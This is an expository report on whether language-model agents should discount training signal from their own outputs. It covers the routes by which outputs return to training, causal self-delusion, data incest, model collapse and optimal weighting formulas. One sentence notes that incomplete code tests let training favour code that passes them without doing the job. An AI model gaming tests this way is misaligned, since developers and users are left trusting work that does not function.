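# Should a learning agent discount training signal from its own outputs?

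## How an agent's outputs get back into its training

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to data or feedback. The best-known examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Early language models learned almost entirely from human-written text. Today much of their training data comes from language models, and some of it comes from the model being trained or its earlier versions. This report calls data from the model itself or its earlier versions *self-generated data*, and data whose content comes from anywhere else *outside data*.

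A model that learns from its own outputs can copy its mistakes and habits along with its good answers, and the retrained model then generates the next batch of examples. One possible remedy is to *discount* self-generated data, giving each example less weight in training than an outside one. Whether that helps depends heavily on which of several quite different routes the outputs take back into training.

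### How a language model learns

In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert defines a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to text. The text is split into tokens, which are chunks of words, and the model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

The first stage, *pretraining*, uses trillions of tokens of text. The training program shows the model a stretch of a document and raises the probability the model assigns to the token that came next. Formally, it maximises the sum of log P(token | preceding tokens) over all positions in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, describes how the program feeds in the true next token after each prediction, even where the model guessed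 wrong. The model's guesses therefore don't enter the data at this stage, although the documents may already contain text that a model wrote.

Pretraining yields a system that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant in *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates a smaller set of example answers, again one token at a time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

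In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the answers itself. A grader gives each answer a number, the *reward*, and the update then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains. The grader may be a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it is often a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code.

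A model under this kind of pressure can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the current model writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. An answer that is as likely as before incurs no penalty, and one that has become a hundred times likelier incurs a penalty of β × log 100, or about 4.6β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes this *KL penalty* as penalizing the model for drifting. According to his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the model after instruction tuning, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement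 learning itself. A fixed reference restrains the model's total movement over many rounds. If developers keep renewing the reference, the penalty restrains only each step, and small steps in one direction add up.

In one *training round*, the current model produces outputs, people or programs filter or score them, and training on the results updates the model's weights. The updated model then produces the outputs for the next round. Rounds follow each other quickly within a reinforcement-learning run, but a round can take months when it runs from one product release to the next.

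### The routes back

Lambert observes in *Lecture 7* that model outputs are now used in every part of post-training: writing prompts, answering them, labelling preferences and checking results. He dates the change to GPT-4-class models, as earlier ones were too unreliable to produce or supervise training data.

The simplest route is for the agent's outputs to become **examples to imitate**. In STaR, a method van Duijn and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, the program keeps the reasoning that reached the correct answer, and the model trains on it. A newer variant, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model as teacher and pupil. The teacher copy gets a hint that the pupil won't have when it is used, and the pupil learns to move towards what the teacher would have written. Lambert gives the example of Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model. A judge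 looks through transcripts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one, and the model learns to produce its hinted continuation without the hint.

Outputs can also return as **labels**. The question comes from outside, and the model supplies an answer, called a *pseudo-label*, that training treats as correct. Sometimes the pseudo-label is the answer the model gives most often over repeated attempts at the same question.

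An agent's outputs can also return to its training as **judgements**, in the form of scores or preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human who picks the better of two answers. That model may be a separate, stronger one, or it may be the model in training. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, for example, one model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers (surveyed in Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*).

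In **self-play**, the agent supplies its own opponents or exercises, so its outputs return to training as the curriculum. One copy may propose problems while another solves them, with the difficulty rising as the solver improves. According to Yang and colleagues, this can go wrong when the generated tasks are invalid, too easy or too hard, or when the play keeps returning to a narrow range of situations.

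**Written memories** can affect an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. Many agents keep a file of what they observed and did, consult it before acting, and occasionally add general reflections on its contents. Developers can also train these notes into the weights, which is called *consolidation*, though the term also covers rewriting them into shorter notes. Behaviour also depends on how strongly retrieval favours each memory. In an exercise Van Duijn and colleagues set their students, a simulated café has two baristas with matched personalities, but retrieval favours unpleasant memories for only one of them. That difference alone can measurably shift behaviour over time.

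The last route, the **public web**, is the hardest to see. People post what models write, and crawlers collect it for the next pretraining run. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detection program on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The detector makes mistakes, but probably too few to change these results much, since it flagged about 1% of pages with .com addresses in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, and about 9% in early 2026. A count by the firm Graphite, which covers only articles and listicles, is higher. Primarily AI-generated pieces have made up around half of new articles since early 2025, according to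 Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

These counts include text from all models. For any one agent, text by another company's model is, strictly speaking, outside data, however similar it sounds, and no count of this kind separates it from the agent's own outputs.

Agent outputs can enter a single model's training data by several routes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it, data from employees' use of internal-only models, and synthetic data that came partly from unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model attributes the synthetic data to "other models". Anthropic does not identify these models, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the synthetic data comes from earlier versions of the same model and how much from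 unrelated ones.

### Who wrote it and who approved it

Suppose a model answers the sum 47 + 38 four times. It correctly writes 85 once, but drops the carry and writes 75 the other three times. A reinforcement-learning program then needs a score for each answer.

In the first run, a calculator marks the answers, giving 1 to the 85 and 0 to each of the three 75s. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these marks into *advantages* by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the agent more likely to answer 85.

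In the second run, the model grades its own answers and drops the carry again while checking, so each 75 gets a 1 and the 85 gets a 0. The advantages are the same numbers as in the first run with their signs reversed, so the right answer gets −1.73 and each wrong one gets +0.58. After the update, the model will produce 75 more often in the next round, and probably approve it more often too.

The agent writes the same text in both runs, and only the approval differs. A rule that halved the weight of everything the agent wrote would halve both updates. In the first run, this would slow useful learning for no benefit. In the second, the model would still move towards 75, at half the speed. Discounting by authorship is therefore poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent writes every answer and the information comes from the grader.

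Yang and colleagues build their survey on a similar separation. They ask where the feedback comes from and, separately, who determines the tasks and environments that produce the experience. They place the sources of feedback on a scale, from human judgement of every answer, to reusable graders that carry human standards, to rewards that no longer rest mainly on human judgement. The last group includes both the calculator and the self-marking model. Running a program or playing a game to its end gives an *outside check*, a test whose result the agent's beliefs do not determine. A model's confidence and the agreement among its own samples are not outside checks. Yang and colleagues point out that a model's finding an answer probable does not establish that the answer is correct.

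Many real systems fall between the two runs. A reward model trained on human preferences adds an outside standard, but only an approximate one. In ZeroGUI, a system for training agents that operate computer programs, a vision-language model judges success from the task instructions and the screenshots. ZeroGUI hides the agent's own claim of success from this model and requires repeated judgements to be unanimous, which reduces false approvals. Outside checks also have gaps. If the tests for a piece of code are incomplete, training can favour code that passes them without doing the job.

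A model can also approve text that it did not write, as when it sorts human-written reviews into good and bad and then trains on its own sorting. A filter that removed only model-written text would miss this case.

### What a discount can mean

The simplest discount is to leave self-generated examples out, which gives them a weight of zero. A *fractional weight* keeps them but multiplies each one's effect on the update by some factor w between 0 and 1. With 900 self-generated examples, 100 outside ones and w = 0.1, the self-generated examples carry 90/190, or 47%, of the total weight.

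A *cap* fixes that share directly. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mixture at round t as

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D_0 + λ_t p_t,

where D_0 is the distribution of human data, p_t is the distribution of the current model's outputs, and λ_t is the synthetic share. A cap keeps λ_t below some bound. Fractional weights and caps sound interchangeable, but they behave differently as generation gets cheaper. If the 900 self-generated examples grow to 9,900 while w stays at 0.1, their share of the total rises from 47% to 91%.

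With a *conditional weight*, an example counts fully if it passes an outside check and little or not at all if it fails. STaR works this way, as does the calculator in the first run above. Finally, developers can *restart* each round from an earlier, fixed model rather than from the latest one. Earlier outputs can then influence the new model only if they remain in the dataset, because the weights they altered are not carried over. The KL penalty with a fixed reference has a similar but weaker effect.

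To apply a zero weight, a fractional weight or a cap, developers need *provenance*, a record of which model wrote, labelled or selected each piece of data. They can check an answer without knowing its source, and a restart requires only a saved copy of the old model.

### What can go wrong, and why developers do it anyway

Training on self-generated data can fail in two ways. One is loss of variety. A model's outputs contain few examples of its rare patterns, so a successor trained on those outputs has less from which to learn them. If a turn of phrase appears in one document in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time. When accuracy and variety both decline over successive models, researchers call this *model collapse*.

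The other failure is *trait amplification*, in which a quirk grows stronger from one round to the next. A mild and well-known case is the frequent use of goblin metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for playful style, with the reuse of model outputs in SFT as part of the loop. Such a quirk can spread while the model remains fully capable, so tests for collapse may well miss it. It also needs something to favour it, such as a grader that scores it highly, whereas rare patterns can disappear through sampling alone.

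Developers keep training models on generated data for practical reasons. Human text is running short. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a projection in which the median year for training to have used up the stock of public human text is 2028. Generated data is also far cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, while a label from a model costs less than one cent. Developers at the frontier also have no stronger model to learn from, which is much of the appeal of self-distillation. Training on generated data does improve models, especially in mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the answers.

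Lambert calls collapse "an outdated worry" and says it mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered outputs. He says developers avoid it in practice by mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering hard for quality. This is a fair description of good practice, but several of these measures are themselves discounts. Mixing in human data lowers the self-generated share, and a filter gives weight only to the outputs that pass it. How useful the filter is depends on where its standard comes from.

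He also passes on a rule of thumb from the early debates over AI feedback, that human preference data is noisier but less biased than synthetic preference data. If it holds, buying more labels helps much more with human data, because the mistakes of many annotators tend to cancel out. A model that forgets to carry when adding will repeat that error however many sums it grades.

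## Why an agent's own actions are not evidence about the world

A weight of zero is the harshest discount, and there is an argument for it from probability theory. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, illustrate it with a statistician who fits a model to data and then draws a simulated sample from the model. She would never treat that sample as new data, because it only reflects what the model already contained. An agent that acts is in a similar position, except that its sample is a move with real consequences. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work out what such an agent should learn from the move and what it should learn from the consequences.

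### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the prize box, a the number of the box someone opens, and o what is inside it (+1 for the prize, −1 for the frog). The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = ½. An expert who knows θ always opens the prize box, so P(a | θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what it contained, but not what the expert knew.

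As a predictor the model does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model now predicts the prize with certainty, and it is right every time.

Now suppose the model chooses instead. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If that choice enters the history in the same form as an expert's choice, the same calculation again gives probability 1 that the prize is in the chosen box. It would have done the same for box 2, had the model picked that. The true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*.

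The expert's choice carried information because θ caused it. θ also affects what the box turns out to contain, which makes it a hidden common cause, or *confounder*, of the choice and the outcome. Nothing about θ went into the model's own choice. The notation for this difference comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality: *do(a)* means that someone set the action to a, as opposed to observing that it was a. To calculate with it, one replaces P(a | θ) with some probability Q(a) that is the same for every θ. It then cancels:

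P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) P(θ) / [Q(a) P(θ = 1) + Q(a) P(θ = 2)] = P(θ).

Choosing a box leaves the agent's beliefs about the boxes where they were, and the predicted chance of a prize stays at ½.

Then the box opens, and there is something to learn. The two ways of updating, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, are

action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

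The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which the second omits. Suppose box 1 contains the frog. The second formula then correctly gives probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. The first gives zero for both boxes, because the model had already assigned the frog zero probability, so the model cannot update.

The action still appears in the last factor of both lines, because the agent has to know which box it opened to learn anything from the frog. Under the rule, then, the agent keeps its actions in the record and learns from their effects, but draws no conclusion from having chosen them. Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system. One hypothesis is that this copy is why people can't tickle themselves.

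### How the error compounds

The damage is clearer in a longer task that Ortega and colleagues simulate, a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 20% on each arm, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The corrected formula lowers the probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. The uncorrected formula also counts the pull as if an expert had made it, and an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best, so the probability rises to 33%. Each further losing pull of arm 3 doubles its odds against any other arm, so the agent can keep losing while becoming more certain that arm 3 is best.

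The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. The uncorrected agent found the best arm in one run and settled on a wrong arm in the other two, once pulling it 19 times for five wins. The corrected agent was mostly pulling the best arm by the second half of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the methods differ.

The corrected rule is Thompson sampling, an algorithm with a long history. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. It then updates only on the result. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, prove that under mild assumptions the agent's behaviour converges to that of the expert best suited to the actual environment.

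Language models face this problem whenever their own output becomes part of their input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In the training data, people who named an author had usually seen the title page, so the model continues as if the name came from someone who had seen it, and assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author.

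In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how mistakes in a model's history affect its later accuracy. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes, and scored only whether the latest step was right. The more mistakes in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a history without mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

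Strictly speaking, this delusion is more about the writer than about the world. A transcript full of wrong sums probably does continue with wrong sums, so inferring that the writer is bad at arithmetic helps a model predict the text but harms it when its task is to get the sums right. The delusion also occurs within a single conversation, without any training. Ortega and colleagues expect that a model retrained on a web corpus full of its own text will only confirm its existing biases.

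### When the correction changes little

If there is no hidden common cause, both formulas give the same answer. A chess position is fully observable, so an expert's move adds no information about the position beyond what is already in the model's input. Including the prize's location in the input has the same effect.

The error also fades when observations are informative enough to outweigh it. If the best arm of the slot machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a losing pull would cut the odds of arm 3 by about two-thirds, even with the mistaken factor included. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes delusion as large when most of the evidence comes from the expert's decisions and little from how the world responds, as with a perfectly consistent expert in a noisy environment.

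An agent's outputs are, however, good evidence about things they cause. If the agent chose a box first and someone then put the prize in it, choosing box 1 would be conclusive evidence that the prize is there. Similarly, an agent that names a file *results.txt* can be confident that a file of that name exists.

### Turning the rule into training

To train a model this way, Ortega and colleagues propose two error signals. For observations they use *factual teaching*, in which the model predicts the environment's next observation and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the observation that occurred. For actions they use *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action, which enters the history. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what it would have done at that point. The loss is −log P(expert's action), so the model gets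 no credit for an action just because it took it. Training then discards the expert's action and continues from the model's.

This requires an expert who can respond during training. Recordings are not enough, because once the model does something the recorded expert did not, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a task with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reviews later methods for this kind of hidden information, which also rely on either a demonstrator who responds during training or a simulator.

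Douglas and colleagues found a way to reduce delusion with self-generated data and without an expert. Their test is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five are random. The model first learns from experts who know the whole code, so in its data every switch is right once it has just been flipped. When the model plays by itself, it confidently predicts that its guesses have opened the lock. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, the KL divergence between the predicted and the true chance that the lock is open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still opened the lock about as often as before, roughly 17% of the time, against 0.05% for a model trained on random play.

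The rule sets only one term within each example to zero. A filter that removed everything the agent had written would have discarded these games and the correction they contained. For a model that learns by predicting the next token, the rule would mean no loss on the agent's tokens and full loss on tokens from the environment, with the agent's tokens kept as context. The model must also be able to tell its own tokens from other people's, since the same word means different things depending on who chose it.

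Reinforcement learning already meets much of this requirement, because an answer provides no training signal until it is marked. If all four answers to 47 + 38 had received the same mark, every advantage would have been zero. The calculator's marks are effects of the model's answers, but any marks the model gives itself are further actions, so the argument for a weight of zero applies to them too.

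An agent's actions do give it evidence about itself. Douglas and colleagues describe a game of three rounds, in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of later picks, and everything else loses. Among players who pick at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond picked a heart later and lost. A model that imitates winners therefore tends to start with a heart, even though it would have followed a first diamond with two more and won. Training the model on its own winning games corrects this, because those games reflect how well it plays. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of such training raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

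### Counting the same evidence twice

The proof assumes that the agent chose without knowing θ, but sometimes an earlier version of it did know. Suppose the agent saw the prize go into box 1, wrote down "box 1" and then lost all record of having looked. The note is the agent's own output, but it is also good evidence of where the prize is. Seeing more copies of the note adds no further evidence.

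Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks call this mistake *data incest*, which McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa define in *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (2003) as the repeated use of identical information as if it were independent. It can easily happen when one sensor passes its estimate to a second, which passes on a combined estimate, and some of the original information eventually returns to the first. If observations travel without tags, a sensor may receive its own without recognizing them (*Sensor Fusion*, lecture, 2010).

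The average of n independent readings, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If a program receives the same reading n times and counts each copy as new, it still reports a variance of σ²/n, but the true variance is σ². Suppose a thermometer reads 20 degrees with a variance of 1, and the program counts this reading nine times. A second, equally precise thermometer reads 24. The correct combined estimate is 22, with a variance of 1/2, but the program gets (9 × 20 + 24) / 10 = 20.4, with a variance of 1/10. It gives the only new information very little weight and overstates the precision of its estimate.

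Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, note that keeping track of shared information is cumbersome and sometimes impossible. The standard fallback is *covariance intersection*. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, it gives

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂ and x/P = ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. For estimates known to be independent, both weights would be 1. Here they sum to 1, so the method never claims more precision than the better of the two estimates had. Given the same reading twice, it returns the original variance, which is correct. Given two independent readings of equal quality, it also returns the original variance, and so wastes half the information. That is the price of not knowing where the data came from.

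The problem is still relevant. Pedroso, Heemels and Batista (2026) give the example of satellites manoeuvring to avoid debris, where false confidence could have serious consequences. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) shows how the problem also affects groups, where agents that watch one another's published actions can accidentally reuse old information and end up with biased estimates.

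A language model can do the same to its successors. Suppose it reads a claim on one web page and repeats it in 10,000 answers, which people post online. The next model then sees 10,001 statements of the claim, all resting on one page. The claim may well be true, but all 10,001 statements together deserve only the weight of that page. If the model had invented the claim, its answers would deserve no weight. The best weight for model outputs in a whole training mixture also depends on how much outside data there is and how noisy it is.

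### What a bounded learner can still gain

Taken too broadly, the argument proves too much. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess knowing only the rules and training entirely on games against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as a paradox. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that if Y results from processing X, then

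I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another and W is whatever one wants to learn about. Processing data cannot add information about the world. By this standard, AlphaZero learned next to nothing, because the rules of chess already determine which moves are good.

The theorem makes no allowance for the cost of computation. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the number 8,633 and the expression 89 × 97 are the same information. Anyone else has to search for the factors, and a learner that stores them saves itself the search next time. Finzi and colleagues build a measure around this. Among all programs that run within a given time limit, take the one that minimises

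length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data with its help.

The first part is the *epiplexity* of the data, the structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The second part is what still looks random to that learner.

The researchers tested this on cellular automata, in which a simple rule updates each cell in a row based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Rule 15 produced periodic results, which the models learned almost at once. Rule 30 produced results that looked random, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced results with structure to find, and the models kept improving as training went on. Generating the data took the same amount of computation for each rule. Computation can therefore create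 something worth learning, but it often creates noise or trivial patterns instead.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trained models on self-play without any natural data and found that they became better at predicting natural datasets they had never seen. But self-play does not automatically produce learnable information. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured the epiplexity, or learnable information, of problems that language models set for self-play. It found that making the problem-setter more capable can even reduce this information if the solver does not improve too.

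Learnable structure can also be false. For example, adding without carrying follows a consistent rule, which a model could learn about as easily as correct addition. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure helps with any particular task.

The objection therefore narrows the rule but does not overturn it. The agent cannot work out which box holds the frog by thinking, so its own statements about facts of that kind should get zero weight. But the factors of 8,633 follow from what the agent already knows, so an output that records them is worth storing if they are correct and finding them took more work than the model does in a single step. Multiplying them shows whether they are correct, while agreement among the model's own samples would not.

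AlphaZero trains on its own games without treating its choice of a move as evidence that the move was good. It learns from who won, which the rules decide, and from the results of its own search, which examines many continuations before choosing a move.

Many language model outputs mix content the model worked out with content it guessed. A model's report on a research paper might contain a total that it carefully calculated from the paper's figures and an author's name that it guessed. The total may be worth learning from, but the guessed name is not, even though the model wrote both.

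## How much weight self-generated data should get

A developer often cannot separate the parts of an output that the model worked out from the parts it guessed, and has to choose one weight for the whole output. The simplest case to analyse is a model that trains on its own outputs with no filter, score or check. This process doesn't favour any output over another, so on average the model stays the same. But every training set is a finite sample, so random differences in each sample change the model slightly, and the next sample is drawn from the changed model.

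### Drift without selection

Take a model that, at some point in a text, writes "however" 30% of the time and "but" the other 70%. Suppose it stores this preference as a single number, the log-odds of "however". In training, each "however" in the data pushes the number up by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and each "but" pushes it down by 0.3. Over the model's own outputs, the average push is

0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

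The same cancellation holds for any model. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives to output x, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since p(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇p(x), the average gradient over the model's own samples is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are.

Outside data does push the model on average. If people write "however" 40% of the time in that position, the average push from their text is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is the difference between their 40% and the model's 30%. When a share λ of the examples comes from the model itself, the average push falls to (1 − λ) × 0.1. It falls because the self-generated examples replace outside examples, not because they pull the other way.

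Self-generated samples also add noise. Suppose a model chooses "however" over another word 30% of the time. Ten outputs might happen to contain four "howevers" instead of three. A successor that fits those outputs writes "however" 40% of the time, and its own samples then centre on 40%, with nothing to draw them back to 30%. If the rounds continue, one of the two words eventually disappears, and it cannot come back because its probability is zero. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, in which gene variants vanish from small populations by chance.

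A simple example shows how fast a model can lose variety when it trains on its own outputs. Suppose the model is a normal distribution, and each round fits a new one to n samples from the last. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small on average. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the previous model's variance. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

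Most runs end up lower than that. The median is about 13%, and a few runs in which the variance grew lift the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the average at 100%, but the median run still falls to about 36%. This is because each round multiplies the variance left by the previous one, so a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99%.

### Replacing the data or keeping it

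Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought model collapse to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They studied a chain in which each model trains on the previous model's outputs. In the Gaussian version, the estimated variance shrinks to zero and the estimated mean drifts further and further from the true mean. With n samples per round and a true variance of σ², each round adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error of the mean, so after 100 rounds that error is about 100 times what it was after the first.

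Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) changed one assumption in the chain above, where each round's data replaces the previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they trained each model on the original data plus everything earlier models had generated, and collapse no longer occurred.

The arithmetic is simple for a mean. In round t, the new batch makes up 1/t of the pool, so it moves the pooled average by only 1/t of its own sampling error, which adds 1/t² of a batch's variance. The total is

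1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645.

The error therefore never exceeds 1.645 times that of the first model. By round 100 the original data is 1% of the pool, but the error is 1.63 times the first model's. It would be 100 times if each round's data replaced the previous data. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved that the same bound holds for a large family of standard statistical models when the samples are large.

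Keeping old data is closer to what developers do, since web pages and archived datasets don't vanish when a new model appears. The result is reassuring about collapse, but it gives no reason to add generated data, because reusing the original dataset alone would give an error of 1, which is lower than 1.645. All the generated examples descend from that dataset, so counting them as new evidence is data incest. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, found the same for linear regression. When no new outside data arrives, the best weight on the original data is 1, and giving half the weight to generated answers multiplies the part of the error due to noise by 1.33.

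The picture changes in a third regime, where each round brings a fresh batch of outside data.

### The best constant weight

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out the best weight for this regime. In each round the developer collects n new outside examples and draws m examples from the previous model, then deletes both after training. Let k = n/m be the number of outside examples per generated one. The new estimate of the mean is

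w × (average of the outside examples) + (1 − w) × (average of the generated examples),

where w is the total weight on outside data.

It is convenient to measure squared error in units of σ²/n, so that a model trained only on the latest outside batch has an error of 1. The error in round t then has three parts. The outside examples contribute w². The generated examples contribute (1 − w)²k through their own sampling error. They also inherit the previous model's error e_{t−1}, which enters with a factor of (1 − w)²:

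e_t = w² + (1 − w)² k + (1 − w)² e_{t−1}.

Setting e_t equal to e_{t−1} gives the level at which the error settles:

e = (w² + (1 − w)² k) / (2w − w²).

This is smallest at

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2.

With equal numbers of outside and generated examples, the best weight, w*, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error at that weight equals w*, so it is also 0.618, compared with 0.667 when the developer pools the two kinds of data.

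The formula also gives the discount on each generated example. Each outside example has weight w/n and each generated one has weight (1 − w)/m, so a generated example counts for k(1 − w)/w of an outside one. At the optimum, w² = k(1 − w), so this ratio equals w*, which is also the total weight on outside data and the remaining error.

| Outside examples per generated one (k) | Best discount, and error at that discount | Error with plain pooling |
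|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.524 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.502 |

Discounting generated examples hardly matters when they are scarce. But when they outnumber outside examples by 100 to 1, pooling the two gives five times the error of the best weighting. As more data is generated, the pooled error never falls below one half, while the error under the best weighting keeps falling towards zero.

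Generated data helps here, even if it contains no new evidence, because the developer has deleted the earlier outside data and the previous model is the only remaining record of it. Sampling from that model is a noisy way to recover that information. He and colleagues show that, for the mean, the weighted update is equivalent to fitting the new data with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. A small w averages over many past rounds, which is why the error can fall so far. At k = 0.1, the error falls quickly, from 0.66 after one round to 0.30 after five, close to its final 0.27.

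The weight does not have to match the formula exactly. Generated examples reduce the error, compared with using only the latest outside batch, as long as each counts for less than two outside examples. The variance is more sensitive to the weighting than the mean, and its expected error grows without limit if the total weight on outside data falls below roughly 1/m, or about 1% when m = 100.

The best policy lies between a fixed fractional weight and a cap. With 100 outside examples and 900 generated ones, the best weight for each generated example is 0.28 times that of an outside example, which gives the generated examples 72% of the total weight. If the 900 grow to 9,900, the best weight falls to about 0.10 and the generated share rises to 90%. Neither a fixed weight nor a fixed cap would be right in both cases.

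He et al. obtained the same formula for a broad class of regression models and for estimating a distribution without assuming its shape. They also tested it on census records by using logistic regression to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. With equal numbers of outside and generated examples over 100 rounds, the error was lowest near a weight of 0.62.

The rule assumes that old outside data is deleted. Privacy law can require this, and He and colleagues cite California's Consumer Privacy Act as a reason to limit retention. A developer who is allowed to keep all of the outside data is better off doing so. After ten rounds, the accumulated outside data alone would give an error of 0.1, far below 0.618.

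The rule also assumes that w stays constant. Garg and colleagues calculated the best weight for each round when k = 1 and got 2/3, then 5/8, then 13/21, which is already 0.619. Adjusting the weight each round therefore gains almost nothing when the two kinds of data are equally plentiful. The gain is larger when generated samples are plentiful and the developer knows the number of rounds, T, in advance. He and colleagues show that with a weight chosen for that T, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log T / T, which is nearly as good as keeping all the old data.

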